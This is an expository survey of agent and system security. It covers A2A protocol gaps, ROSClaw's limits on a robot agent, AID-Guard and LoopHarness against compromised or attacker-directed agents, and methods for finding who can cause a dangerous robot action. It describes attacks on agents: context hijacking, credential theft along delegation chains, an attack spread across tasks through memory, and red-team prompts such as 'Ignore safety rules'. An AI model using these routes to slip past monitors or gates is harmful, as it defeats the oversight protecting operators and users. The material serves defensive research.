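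When agents belong to separate organizations, the protocol between them is part of the specification. One such protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to find other agents and delegate tasks to them. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found 11 gaps in version 1.0.0 through which a party could cause harm even while meeting every requirement and recommendation in the specification and turning on every optional safeguard.

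One concerns contexts, which hold the history of a conversation across several tasks. A client can start a new task in an existing context by sending the context's identifier. The server checks that the task and the context are consistent, but the protocol also needs the condition

owns(client, context) or authorized(client, context)

If a server doesn't check that a context belongs to the client using it, a client that knows the identifier of someone else's context can receive answers based on that person's history and add false material to it. The attacker must first learn the identifier, which may be hard if servers choose identifiers at random. Unitree's cloud service had nearly the same gap when it gave a robot's key to any valid account.

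Another gap appears when agents delegate in a chain. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes it to B, which passes it to C. Each agent can identify only its direct caller. If C needs a password for an outside service, its request goes back through B and A to the user, with nothing to show that it came from C. The password returns by the same route, so a malicious B can keep it and use it again. Like Hardy's compiler, A makes a request without being able to indicate whose authority is behind it. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that only the intended recipient can use.

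Agents also advertise their own skills. The protocol lets an agent sign its description, which shows who published it but not whether it is true. A dishonest agent can say it is able to review medical records, receive them and return an invented result without breaking a rule. The proposed fix is a signed statement from a third party that the agent has the skill. This would help a client choose an agent, but an agent with the skill could still copy the records.

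Protocols normally leave some protection to whoever builds the software, and a careful server can check who owns a context without any change to A2A. Delegation is harder for one developer to fix, because the record of identities is useful only if every agent in the chain passes it on. That record therefore has to be part of the protocol.

The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 statements and then into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions, which they searched for attacks. They found 17 candidates, 11 of which survived automated and human review. The paper gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.6 percent. With a precision of 73.3 percent, that requires a recall of 100 percent, which can only mean recall among the tool's own candidates, so it doesn't show that A2A has only 11 gaps. For the three gaps described here, the attack was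 possible in formal models with A2A's existing protections and no longer possible once the researchers added the missing rule. They have not yet reproduced the attacks on running agents. A2A's steering committee is working with them on the context and delegation gaps.

### Limiting the interfaces a robot's agent can use

The warehouse robot's speed limit failed partly because commands could reach the motors another way and someone could change the setting. An agent controlling a robot may have tools that let it do both. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy component that addresses this for robots running ROS 2, a common robotics framework in which programs communicate over named interfaces.

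ROSClaw refuses any direct speed command above 1.0 m/s and any turn faster than 1.5 radians per second. On its own, this rule would leave other command channels, services and settings open, so the designers added an allowlist of the only interfaces the agent may use. On the wheeled TurtleBot3, the agent may send speeds on one channel, give destinations to the navigation software and read the sensors, but it may not call services or change settings. The allowlist also blocks any interface the engineers forget to consider, which a list of forbidden interfaces would leave open.

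The team gave each of four models available in early 2026 ten prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules", and repeated each prompt ten times. ROSClaw blocked at least one proposal in 9 percent of trials with GPT-5.2, 14 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, 31 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. All four rates were higher on the four-legged Unitree Go2 and highest on the humanoid G1, which both have more interfaces for an agent to try.

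Cardenas and colleagues report that ROSClaw blocked 100 percent of out-of-policy actions. But they counted an action as out of policy if ROSClaw blocked it, so the figure was almost bound to be 100 percent. It confirms that refused commands did not run, but it cannot show whether the policy allowed harmful ones.

When the agent gives a destination, ROSClaw checks that it used the permitted interface, and the navigation software then chooses the speeds. The ROSClaw team says that avoiding collisions and keeping the robot inside a work area require additional layers. The team offers an optional guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 m of an obstacle, but this distance stays the same whatever the robot's speed. ROSClaw also covers only the agent's own calls, so an attacker using the route that Laflamme found into the Go2 through its messaging system would bypass it.

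### Authorizing the effect

Approving a call is of little use if it changes before it takes effect. Suppose a user approves one reimbursement email with a particular recipient and attachment. A compromised agent could swap the attachment after the approval, much as the malware on RAVEN II changed motor commands after the software had checked them. Or the email service might send the message but its reply might get lost, and the agent would then send the email again.

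Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, attach the authorization to the effect. The user approves an exact list of effects, and each attempt receives a single-use authorization for one exact request. The component that holds the email credentials compares the request with the approved one just before sending it, and has the service confirm that any relevant state has not changed. If no reply comes, the authorization remains used up. AID-Guard issues a replacement only after the service confirms that nothing happened and that it will reject the original request if it arrives late. For each reserved use r, the design aims to guarantee

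number of effects(r) ≤ 1

The agent can be entirely under the attacker's control, but the guarantee depends on four trusted parts:

- the screen on which the user approves the list, together with the registries and the key that signs the approval;
- the code that works out what a request means, who is making it and which policy applies;
- the database of authorizations and its clock;
- the component that holds the credentials and contacts the service.

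The service must also behave as its contract specifies, for instance by recognizing a repeated request. Every path to the effect must also go through AID-Guard. In the payment example, the access key in the file would break this assumption. The prototype checked an inventory of 39 items its maintainers had listed, but it does not search for paths they left out. Proving such an inventory complete is a separate problem.

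When the researchers let an attacker submit calls directly, all 44 attacks succeeded without protection. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. In a related test, they instructed a model to carry out the attacks. AID-Guard contained all 44, compared with 30 for Progent, which restricts tool calls, and 15 for Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt.

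The approved lists in these tests came from the benchmark's own reference answers, so the results show how well AID-Guard enforces a correct specification but not whether users could write one. Tong and colleagues also found that agents completed far fewer harmless tasks with the strictest lists. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48, down from 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. With Spotlighting, DeepSeek still completed 41, and there were also no unsafe effects in 144 ordinary attack episodes, so AID-Guard's advantage appeared only when the agent was following the attacker. AID-Guard also raised the median time for an operation from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds.

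### Declared scope and the operator's intent

Some agents run unattended for days, repeatedly finding work, doing it and storing what they learn. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that the usual safeguards start afresh with each task while the agent's memory carries over. An attacker can spread an attack over several tasks so that no single one looks dangerous, as with the false account number stored on Monday. Repetition alone also adds up. If a safeguard fails on 5 percent of tasks, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 tasks is

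1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The LoopHarness system keeps its safety records from task to task. Under its fixed rules, an irreversible action counts as authorized if it has a valid token, stays within the declared scope, comes from a source entitled to request it, and is covered by the terms of the goal. The rules detect an unauthorized action that fails any of these tests, but if it passes all four, only a separate checking model might catch it.

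Let m be the most irreversible actions the agent can take per round, B the number of suspect actions after which the system stops it, and δ the lowest probability that the checking model catches a round containing an invisible unauthorized action. Then, however long the agent runs,

visible unauthorized actions ≤ B + m − 1

expected invisible unauthorized actions ≤ m / δ

The first limit holds even if the checking model works for the attacker. The second can be weak. With three actions per round and a 10 percent chance of detection in each round, it allows an average of 30 actions.

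Of 1,000 simulated attacks, 0.1 percent succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4 to 97.6 percent against the alternatives. With LoopHarness, the agent still completed 96.9 percent of the corresponding harmless tasks. Each attack broke a rule that LoopHarness enforces, and the alternatives did not keep the necessary records, so the experiment tested enforcement and not whether the rules were sufficient. The persistent records also have a drawback, because the recorded risk never falls after certain warnings. In one test of this setting, the agent never completed its full list of tasks.

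An invisible unauthorized action is by definition inside the scope that the operator declared. Wu, Jia and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is between the declared scope and the operator's intent, and that operators can reduce it by declaring a narrower scope. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it relies on strong assumptions that rule out bypasses: every irreversible call must pass through one gate, and the attacker must not be able to forge keys or change the safety code. Where these assumptions hold, the remaining problem is the operator's to fix, because even better enforcement would still allow any action that the declared scope permits.

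The $450 payment to a false account is one such action. The operator declared "supplier invoices up to $500" and meant invoices paid to the suppliers' real accounts. A list of approved account numbers would make the payment a visible violation, but somebody would have to update the list for every new supplier. AID-Guard's tests suggest that this work can grow quickly. Of the 38 harmless tasks that failed only under its strictest lists, 33 failed because the agent used an approved tool with details that differed from the approved ones.

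## How can one work out who is able to make a dangerous action happen?

AID-Guard and LoopHarness both assume that every route to an irreversible action passes through one gate. Testing this for a particular system means working out who could cause the action by any means, including people who never use the gate. A list of permissions does not show this, and a diagram of the normal workflow usually leaves out software updates, password recovery and repairs.

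Wu and colleagues, whose definition of bypass fits the robot's maintenance connection, describe a procedure for this called authority decomposition. It takes one dangerous action and lists groups that could each make the action happen without a decision from anyone outside the group.

### From the action to the parties who can cause it

The analyst first names a change of state. In Wu and colleagues' worked example, an appliance signs documents with a secret key it holds, and the change is that a signature on one particular document comes into existence. This is a separate event from the request, the approval and the command, because an approved request can still fail a later check and a signature can appear without approval. An operation with several points of no return needs a separate analysis for each, since a payment process that ends in an error message may already have moved the money.

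Next, the analyst sorts the components into trust domains. A trust domain is a group of components that one party controls or that a single compromise would capture. The number of components on a diagram is a poor guide to the number of domains. Wu and colleagues compare two versions of a system in which an AI agent transfers money using the same four functional components. If one party administers and updates all four, they form a single domain, which can post a transfer alone. If a second party runs the final check and controls its updates, there are two domains, and neither can post a transfer without the other. Sometimes the analyst has to split a single device between domains, for example when one company controls its keys and another controls its firmware.

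The signing appliance has three domains. C prepares and sends commands, B runs the check and the ordinary signing function, and A administers the appliance.

The analyst then lists what each domain can do. The ordinary powers are easy to find. C can send a command, and B can accept or refuse it and produce the signature. The list also has to include rarely used powers, such as updating software, recovering lost credentials, overriding a refusal, switching off a check and doing maintenance. On the appliance, A can install maintenance firmware and use it to sign directly.

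Some conditions, such as the power being on, belong to the environment. But if somebody outside the group can decide whether to release the key, the model should include that decision. Calling it "availability" hides a party whose cooperation the attacker needs. The opposite mistake is to treat a component that always responds the same way as if it could refuse, which makes an attack look harder than it is.

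From these powers the analyst builds the routes. Where a step has several prerequisites joined by AND, the route includes all of them. Where there are alternatives joined by OR, each alternative gives a separate route. Where a rule requires some number k out of n approvals, a route includes exactly k. A route can also begin by changing the system, in which case whoever makes the change is part of the route. The appliance has two:

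- C sends the command AND B accepts it AND B signs.
- A installs the maintenance firmware AND A signs with it.

For each route w, the analyst writes down Req(w), the set of domains it needs. The ordinary route needs {C, B} and the maintenance route needs {A}. A group X can cause the action if it includes every domain that some route needs:

X is sufficient ⇔ Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one route w

Finally, the analyst discards every set that contains a smaller sufficient one. For instance, {A, C} is discarded because A can produce a signature without C. The remaining sets, {C, B} and {A}, are the minimal sufficient coalitions. The administrator can therefore sign anything alone, even though the designers meant B's check to decide what gets signed.

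Identifying which domain controls each component matters most for approval rules. Suppose a company requires two of its three managers to approve a payment. If each manager controls their own credentials and a separate party releases the money, a payment requires two managers and the releasing party to cooperate. But if one IT department can recover all three managers' credentials, it can supply both approvals itself, and the payment system will still count them as satisfying the rule.

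Engineers have long used fault trees to find the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident, and security analysts use attack trees in a similar way. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have invented these graph techniques. Their new procedure combines them with a record of who controls each step, and counts an update or a password reset as another way to cause the action.

### Four conditions for an independent check

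The list of coalitions shows who can cause the action, but not whether a particular check restrains anybody. Wu and colleagues give four conditions for determining that. Let X be the party or group that the check is meant to restrain.

- No alteration: X alone cannot change the rule that the check applies.
- No satisfaction: X alone cannot supply everything the check needs in order to accept.
- No disablement: X alone cannot remove the check, replace it or force it to accept, while leaving the action possible.
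- No bypass: every route to the action passes through the check, whoever uses the route.

The conditions "no alteration", "no satisfaction" and "no disablement" are relative to X, so a check can meet them for one party and fail them for another. The "no bypass" condition applies to the whole system. The words "while leaving the action possible" distinguish disablement from sabotage, since an attacker who breaks the appliance so that it can no longer sign has done damage but has not obtained a signature.

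Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. Suppose the manufacturer removes the appliance's maintenance firmware, so that every signature has to pass through B's check. The no-bypass condition now holds, but C could still defeat the check if it had the power to update the acceptance rule. Even if nobody could change the rule, C could satisfy it alone if the rule depended only on credentials and approvals that C controlled. C might also be able to force the check to accept.

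The conditions can overlap, since a new version of the check's software may both change its rule and disable the check. The no-alteration condition counts even changes that make the check stricter. Wu and colleagues use this condition to establish who controls the rule, and have a narrower test for changes that weaken it.

A check may also fail to restrain a party that cannot cause the action alone. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs on behalf of a client computer. In one version, the module signs whenever the client supplies the right credentials and approvals, all of which the client controls. In another, signing also requires a local condition that the module's own domain controls. The minimal coalition in both versions is the client and the module, because the module has to make the signature. But in the first version,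 an attacker who captures the client only needs the module to keep working normally, so a coalition of two does not always mean that an attacker has to capture two parties. Checking the no-satisfaction condition reveals when a member contributes work but no independent decision.

Some parties that can cause an action can also suppress every record that contradicts their account and decide which record is official. Moving the logs to an independent custodian makes these parties easier to hold responsible, but they can still cause the action.

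### The warehouse robot's coalitions

For the warehouse robot, the dangerous change of state is that the wheels exceed the speed limit while somebody is near:

person(t) and v_wheel(t) > 0.5 m/s

A signing appliance is supposed to produce signatures, so some coalition has to be able to cause one. Nobody ever wants the robot to take the dangerous action, so ideally no coalition could cause it.

Suppose there are three trust domains. P is the robot's network, including the service that changes v_max and the connection that carries the "person near" signal. M is the maintenance account, which can log in to the maintenance connection. U is the firmware signer, who also runs the server that the robot automatically fetches and installs updates from. The environment includes a person walking into the aisle and the navigation software requesting high speeds. It also includes the verified limiter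 and the motor driver, which follow their programs.

| Route | What the attacker does | Domain needed | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance connection | Logs in and sends a speed straight to the motor driver | M | No bypass |
| Speed setting | Raises v_max | P | No alteration |
| False signal | Reports that nobody is near | P | No satisfaction |
| Firmware update | Signs and sends a program without the limit | U | No disablement |

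The minimal sufficient coalitions are {P}, {M} and {U}. Any of these three parties can cause the dangerous speed without help from the other two.

The last column gives the main failure for each route, but some routes break more than one condition. A firmware update changes the rule as well as disabling it. Raising v_max to 2.0 m/s, the robot's top speed, leaves the limiter with nothing to reduce, so one could also call that disablement, but listing a route matters more than classifying it.

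P has two routes, so closing one leaves the coalitions unchanged. For example, if the engineers authenticated the "person near" signal, P could still raise v_max. Someone who looked only at the coalitions would see no improvement, even though the engineers would have done half the work needed to remove P.

The list of coalitions can also omit a route. Suppose the robot installed an update only after a command from its own network. The firmware route would then need both P and U. Since P alone is already sufficient, {P, U} is not minimal, so the analyst would discard it and list only {P} and {M}. The firmware route would still exist, and {P, U} would appear on the list once the engineers had closed both routes that P can use alone. The analyst should therefore keep the full list of routes as well as the coalitions.

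The result also depends on how the analyst draws the domains. The warehouse manager is allowed to change v_max, and the model above treats the manager's account as part of P, on the assumption that whoever controls the network can take it over. If the account is independent, the manager is a fourth party who can cause the action alone. If one contractor both maintains the robots and signs their firmware, M and U are a single domain, which shortens the list without making the warehouse safer. When people disagree about how to assign the domains, Wu and colleagues recommend running the analysis under each plausible assignment. They also warn against using the size of a coalition as a safety score.

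### From five domains to three

Wu and colleagues also applied the procedure to a real design, a signing device from Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. They disclose that all three of them work for Havenlon and that the company funded the paper. Outsiders cannot yet check the analysis because the firmware and design documents behind it are not public. The main result is unflattering to the company, so favorable bias is less of a worry there, but the researchers still chose which action and which powers to examine.

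A normal signature involves five domains. A Linux computer sends the request, and the user and an online service each sign it. A component called the Arbiter checks both signatures and forwards the request to a security component, which produces the final signature with a protected key.

The Arbiter checks the two incoming signatures against certificates stored in the device, and the Linux computer can replace those certificates. In the firmware they inspected, Wu and colleagues found no separate approval step for the replacement and no check on the sender's role or the new certificates' issuer. Whoever controls the Linux computer can therefore install certificates that match their own keys and sign in place of both the user and the online service. This route needs only three domains: the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the security component.

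The request still passes through the Arbiter, so this is not a bypass. The Linux computer fails the no-alteration condition because it can change whose signatures the Arbiter trusts. It then fails the no-satisfaction condition because it can supply everything the Arbiter needs to accept the request. A diagram of normal signing would not show either problem, because replacing a certificate is not part of normal signing.

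Wu and colleagues' count of "three domains" probably overstates how much an attacker has to capture. They emphasize that the Linux computer still cannot complete a signature alone, which is true under their way of counting. But they also say that the Arbiter evaluates mechanically once it has the command and the signatures. If the security component also just follows its program, an attacker who controls the Linux computer can obtain a signature while the other two components work normally. Counting the robot's limiter in the same way would add a second domain to the false-signal route and obscure the fact that somebody on the network can carry out the attack alone.

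The three-domain coalition is minimal only among the routes that Wu and colleagues found in the material they inspected. They leave open whether devices in use have other routes, for example through updates, debugging, recovery or the manufacturer. The starting figure of five assumes that different parties control the Arbiter and the security component, which the documents do not establish. The researchers did not record how long their analyses took. They also did not compare the procedure with an ordinary security review, so it is unclear whether it finds more than an experienced reviewer would.

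### Letting a computer search for causes

An analyst can carry out authority decomposition by hand, but may overlook a route. Earlier methods let a computer search for routes, but they need a more detailed model of how the system behaves.

Murray and Lowe's method, from *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments* (2007), takes a model of the system as a set of processes that interact through events, written in a notation called CSP. The analyst chooses a party and an unwanted event e. Let A be the set of events in which the party takes part. In the simplest version of the test, the party can cause e if there is a sequence of events s for which

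e can follow s, but e cannot follow s∖A

where s∖A is the same sequence with the party's events removed.

They tried this on Hardy's story of the confused deputy, with a user named Alice, a compiler named Carol and a billing file named Bill. A conventional analysis confirmed that Alice could never gain permission to write to Bill. The authority analysis found that she could still cause Bill to be overwritten. The checking program FDR produced a sequence in which Alice runs Carol with Bill as the output file, and Carol writes to Bill. Carol would not have written to Bill without Alice's request.

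Models often leave some choices open, which complicates the test. Suppose a model allows event *b* to happen whether or not event *a* has happened first. The simple test then finds no causation. But a programmer might build a version in which *b* happens only after *a*, and in that version *a* does cause *b*. Murray and Lowe therefore count a party as able to cause an event if it could do so in at least one version that the model permits. To check this, FDR compares two copies of the system, one with the party's events and one without, and looks for a case in which the second can refuse to continue as the first did. Murray (2010) later used CSP to study reusable security designs for capability systems in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*.

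Given a suitable model of the robot, this method would find that P can cause the dangerous speed. But it tests one chosen set of events at a time, so the analyst would have to repeat it for every party and combination of parties to find the minimal coalitions. It can also miss harm that a party causes by doing nothing. Suppose the limiter treats the area as empty until it receives a message that someone is near, and an attacker on the network withholds that message. The robot then speeds past the person, and removing the attacker's events changes nothing because there are none. To catch this, the analyst would have to model blocking a message as an event.

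In *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking*, Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay (2019) automated the search for minimal sets of components rather than parties. Their program takes a digital circuit, a list of conditions that must always hold, and a maximum number of time steps. An attacker can control any set of the circuit's logic gates and latches (one-bit memory cells) and force each one to 0 or 1 at every step. For each condition, the program looks for the smallest sets that let an attacker break it.

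In a small example, a latch v starts at 1. A gate g outputs 1 only when another gate, h, outputs 1 and v is 0. At each step, v takes the opposite of g's last value. The condition is that g never outputs 1. It holds without an attacker, because v stays at 1 and keeps g at 0. An attacker who controls g can break the condition directly, and one who controls v can set v to 0 and break it when h outputs 1. An attacker who controls only h cannot break it, so the minimal sets that let an attacker break the condition are {v} and {g}.

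The program starts with the attacker who controls nothing and adds components one at a time. Since a larger set can do anything a smaller one can, the program skips any set that contains a successful smaller one. It also ignores components that cannot influence the condition. These savings are essential because the seven circuits in the main test averaged 8,306 gates and 517 latches, or about 2^8823 possible attackers. To make the search manageable, the researchers considered only attackers who control latches, looked for minimal sets of at most three, and allowed ten time steps. Within about ten minutes per condition, the program classified an average of 79 to 99 percent of the possible attackers, depending on the circuit. When it did not skip the larger sets, it classified an average of no more than 20 percent on any circuit.

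These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If one latch is enough to break a condition, then half of all possible sets can break it, because half of them include that latch. With six such latches, the share is

1 − 2⁻⁶ ≈ 98.4%

For one condition in the paper, the program found six such latches and classified exactly that share. The remaining 1.6 percent could still include minimal sets of four or more latches, because the program did not look for sets that large.

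The limit on time steps can also make an attack look harder than it is. For another condition in the same circuit, the program found ten minimal sets, averaging two latches each, with a limit of one step. With a limit of ten steps, it found 27 latches that could each break the condition alone. Every attack the program reports is possible in the model, but if it finds none, there may still be one that takes more steps than the limit allows.

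On a model of the robot, attacker classification would identify the "person near" signal, v_max, the limiter's output and the motor driver's input, any one of which is enough to cause the dangerous speed. It would cover the maintenance connection even if nobody had remembered it, because it assumes that an attacker might set the motor driver's input by any means. Authority decomposition would miss that route unless the analyst listed it. But attacker classification would not show that P controls both the signal and v_max, or whether anybody can reach the motor driver's input. Neither paper combines the methods, but an analyst could do so by first finding the minimal sets of components and then looking up who controls each one.

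### Whether a defender can still prevent the harm

A group that can cause an action may still fail if a defender responds in time. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) treat the attacker and the defender as players in a turn-based game. The analyst supplies a model of the possible moves, a rule for what must never happen, and a rule that limits what the attacker may do.

The computer works backward from the forbidden states, which count as lost. When it is the attacker's turn, a state is lost if at least one permitted move leads to a lost state. When it is the defender's turn, a state is lost only if every permitted move leads to a lost state. The computer repeats this until it finds no more lost states. If the starting state is not lost, a safe defense exists, and the computer can list the moves that preserve it. Otherwise, no defense works in the model.

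Hsain and Almuhammadi tested this on a network of five computers: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup. The attacker starts in the gateway and may use at most two destructive actions. The defender must keep at least three computers running and never let the attacker compromise or destroy both the database and the backup at the same time. Of the model's 150,000 states, 100,000 already break these rules, and the attacker can force a violation from another 26,270. That leaves 23,730 safe states, including the starting one.

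The researchers analyzed five versions of the network and its rules, and found that each had a safe defense. They then trained two learning programs to play attacker and defender within the safe states, and measured how many computers stayed clean, meaning connected, undamaged and free of the attacker. An average of 22.7 percent were clean in a version with links between nearly all the computers, compared with 80.7 percent in a version without a forgotten VPN link from the gateway to the workstation. Yet these two versions had almost the same number of safe states, 23,310 and 23,858.

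A guarantee that the defender can obey the two rules is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network the attacker will hold in the meantime. The exact percentages depend on how well both programs learned to play, so they are not worst-case figures. The difference is still too large to ignore when choosing between two designs.

The method assumes that an attacker cannot take over the defender's controls. If an attacker can take over the account that disconnects infected computers, the model describes the wrong game, and authority decomposition is better suited to finding that problem. The model also lets both players see every computer's true state, even though one possible state is a compromise the defender has not noticed. The computed defense may therefore respond to break-ins that a real defender would miss. The method covers only turn-based systems whose moves have predictable results.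 Each extra computer in this network would multiply the number of states by five.

The attacker's rule needs particular care because, as Hsain and Almuhammadi prove, restricting the attacker further can never reduce the number of safe states. This creates the same moral hazard that Murray and van Oorschot identified in security proofs. One way to test for it is to relax the rule and rerun the analysis. When Hsain and Almuhammadi allowed unlimited destructive actions, the number of safe states fell from 23,730 to 20,526, but the starting state remained safe.

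## How is that analysis turned into requirements that a system enforces?

The coalition analysis found three parties who could each make the warehouse robot drive past a person at up to 2.0 m/s: whoever controls its network (P), the holder of the maintenance account (M) and the firmware signer (U). To turn this into requirements, the engineers take each party's route to that outcome and rule out something it depends on.

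### Four requirements for the warehouse robot

1. The motor driver accepts speed commands only from the limiter.
2. The limit v_max is part of the signed firmware and changes only when the firmware does.
3. The person sensor has its own wire to the limiter, and the limiter treats a lost signal as "person near".
4. The robot installs firmware only if U has signed it and an on-site key holder, S, turns a physical key in the robot.

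| Route | Domains needed before | Domains needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance connection | M | Route closed |
| Speed setting | P | U and S |
| False signal | P | Route closed, if nobody can deceive the sensor |
| Firmware update | U | U and S |

Every remaining route needs both U and S, so the minimal sufficient coalition is now {U, S}. U can send out a signed program, but the robot will not install it until S turns the key, and S cannot sign a program.

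This holds only if U has never signed anything dangerous. Suppose U once signed a test version with v_max at 2.0 m/s, for use on an empty track. S could install that version without U's help, and {S} would be sufficient. The robot must therefore also reject old versions and versions meant for other machines. The motor driver's own software needs the same protection. In the Jeep Cherokee attack, the researchers reached the brakes by replacing the software on a secondary chip.

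The key adds little if S turns it whenever an update arrives, because an attacker who has captured U only has to wait for S to turn it. S needs grounds for refusing. For example, S could turn the key only after an independent reviewer has built the program from its source code and rerun the proof of the speed limit. Also, if one administrator can replace both U's signing key and S's physical key, that administrator can cause the dangerous speed without anyone else's help.

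The result {U, S} also rests on assumptions about the hardware and the building:

- Nobody can deceive the sensor, for instance by covering it or by wearing something it does not register.
- The sensor sees far enough. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² travels almost 1.9 m while slowing from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s, so the sensor has to detect people at least that far beyond the distance that counts as near.
- Nobody opens the casing and connects to the wires inside.
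- The wheels turn no faster than the motor driver orders, even on a ramp.

If one of these assumptions is false, an attack route reopens. For example, someone who could blind the sensor without triggering a fault could attack alone, without a password.

The requirements also have drawbacks. A technician can no longer drive the robot when its computer is down, and an urgent security fix has to wait until somebody visits each robot with a key. The requirements address only one dangerous action, so P can still order the robot to stop across a fire exit, which needs its own analysis.

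### Deriving a constraint from a control diagram

All four requirements came from routes somebody had already found. STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced in 2013, instead works from a diagram of who controls what. It is a security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method Leveson developed at MIT.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here an injury to a person, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, here a robot moving faster than 0.5 m/s near somebody. They then draw the control structure. The manager sets v_max, the navigation software requests a speed, the limiter passes a speed to the motor driver, and the sensor reports back to the limiter. For each control action on the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. For the limiter's action of holding the speed down, the method's four standard cases give:

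- The limiter does not hold the speed down when a person is near.
- It holds the speed down when that is itself dangerous, as when the robot is blocking a fire exit.
- It acts too late, after the robot has reached the person.
- It stops too soon, while the person is still there.

The last case yields a constraint: the limiter must not lift the limit while a person is near. The analysts next ask what could make it do so anyway, including what an attacker could do on purpose. Somebody might forge an "aisle clear" message, replay an old one, or block the message that a person has arrived. A limiter that waits to hear about people before slowing down is vulnerable to all of these, so the analysts tighten the constraint. The limiter may pass on more than 0.5 m/s only if it has a reading, at most 0.1 seconds old and from a sensor nobody else can write to, that the aisle is clear:

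v_out(t) > 0.5 m/s ⇒ clear(t′) for some t′ between t − 0.1 s and t

The 0.1 seconds is a choice. At 2.0 m/s the robot covers at most 0.2 m in that time, so the engineers would add 0.2 m to the sensor's required range.

A missing message let the robot go fast under the original condition, near(t) ⇒ v_out(t) ≤ v_max, but makes it slow down under the new one. STPA-Sec's questions about missing and late actions lead directly to the new condition, while Murray and Lowe's test for causation can miss a withheld message.

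However, the method depends on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the technician, the questions won't lead them to the maintenance connection. STPA-Sec also doesn't calculate which parties could cause the harm together, so it can only complement the coalition analysis.

### Saying what an effect requires

The tightened constraint has the form "fast only if clear". Most program specifications have the opposite form and state conditions that are enough to produce an effect, such as "if the caller supplies the right password, the money moves". Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2020) argued in *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* that these sufficient conditions are inadequate when a program has to work alongside unknown and possibly malicious code. Its specification also needs necessary conditions, without which the effect cannot happen.

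The bank account in Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity Specifications for Robustness*, shows the difference. An account has a balance and a password. Its transfer operation moves 100 from one account to another if the caller gives the right password, and otherwise changes nothing. Consider three versions of the program:

- In the first, the owner sets the password once and nobody can change it.
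- In the second, anyone can replace the password at any time.
- In the third, replacing the password requires the old one.

All three versions have the same transfer operation, and each meets its ordinary specification. But a thief can steal from the second by setting a new password and using it to make a transfer.

A first attempt at a necessary condition would be that the balance never falls unless somebody calls transfer with the correct password. The second version satisfies even that, since the thief's password is correct by the time of the theft. The condition that works concerns the present and the whole future. If the balance is ever going to fall, somebody outside the program must have access to the current password now. Mackay and colleagues write conditions of this kind as

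from A₁ to A₂ onlyIf A₃

This means the system can get from a state where A₁ holds to a later state where A₂ holds only if A₃ holds at the start. For the account, A₁ is that the balance equals b, A₂ is that it is less than b, and A₃ is that some outside object has access to the password. The first and third versions satisfy this condition, but the second does not.

The condition is hard to prove because it covers everything an attacker might do. It is equivalent to

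for all code: {A₁ and not A₃} code {not A₂}

The condition means that if A₁ holds and A₃ does not, no program the attacker runs can end with A₂ true. There are infinitely many such programs, but Mackay and colleagues show that outside code can affect the balance only by calling the account's own operations. They therefore need to check only that finite list of operations, one step at a time, and can combine the results to cover any sequence of calls. They proved the condition for the bank account with the Coq proof checker.

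A new operation can break the condition even if the existing ones don't change, so developers have to redo the check when they extend the program. Forbidding all new operations would be simpler, but the 2020 paper points out that this would also rule out a harmless operation that counts deposits.

The guarantee protects an account's owner, who has the password, when dealing with someone who does not. The owner can give the account to an untrusted program to receive a payment, and if that program has no way to reach the password, it cannot take money out. The 2022 logic did not allow the protected program to call outside code. Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Reasoning about External Calls*. In their example, a shop asks a buyer to pay by calling the buyer's own code and handing it the shop's account. They prove that the shop's balance cannot fall during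 the call, provided that the buyer had no way to reach the account's key beforehand and the shop's program never gives keys away.

The 2020 paper treats the power to cause an effect as belonging to a set of objects, because it often takes several acting together. This makes it easy to write the robot's coalition result as a necessary condition. For any group G,

G can cause the dangerous speed ⇒ U ∈ G and S ∈ G

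Unlike the four requirements, this statement refers to no particular port, setting or signal, so it would also forbid a route that nobody has thought of, such as a diagnostic mode added next year. But the proof methods for it apply to small programs in languages that keep a program's data private and prevent forged references to objects. Mackay and colleagues note that without private data, the two good versions of the account would be no safer than the bad one. On the robot, requirement 1 has to supply that privacy, because an attacker who can write directly to the motor driver can bypass the operations the engineers checked.

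### From a list of access rights to enforced isolation

An operating-system kernel can provide the privacy for software components on the same computer. The seL4 kernel does this with capabilities like those in Dennis and Van Horn's design. A program cannot send a message, read a piece of memory or stop another program unless it holds a capability for that action.

Engineers would probably make mistakes if they set up the capabilities by hand. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, a system the size of a drone's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The engineers therefore write a short description of the components and their connections in a framework called CAmkES. For the warehouse robot, the description could list the navigation software, the network software and the limiter, with one connection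 from navigation to the limiter and one from the limiter to the motor interface. A tool expands this description into a complete list of objects and capabilities. When the computer starts, the first program to run, the initialiser, creates exactly what is on the list. From then on, the kernel refuses any operation for which a component has no capability.

Several proofs connect the description to what happens on the machine. One shows that the detailed list allows the same connections between components as the short description. Another, called authority confinement, shows that no component can gain more access than the policy gives it, whatever the programs do. This is similar to the larger sets Miller used to bound a party's eventual authority. A third, integrity, shows that a component can modify only the data the policy allows it to modify. There is also a proof of confidentiality, but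 it does not cover timing channels.

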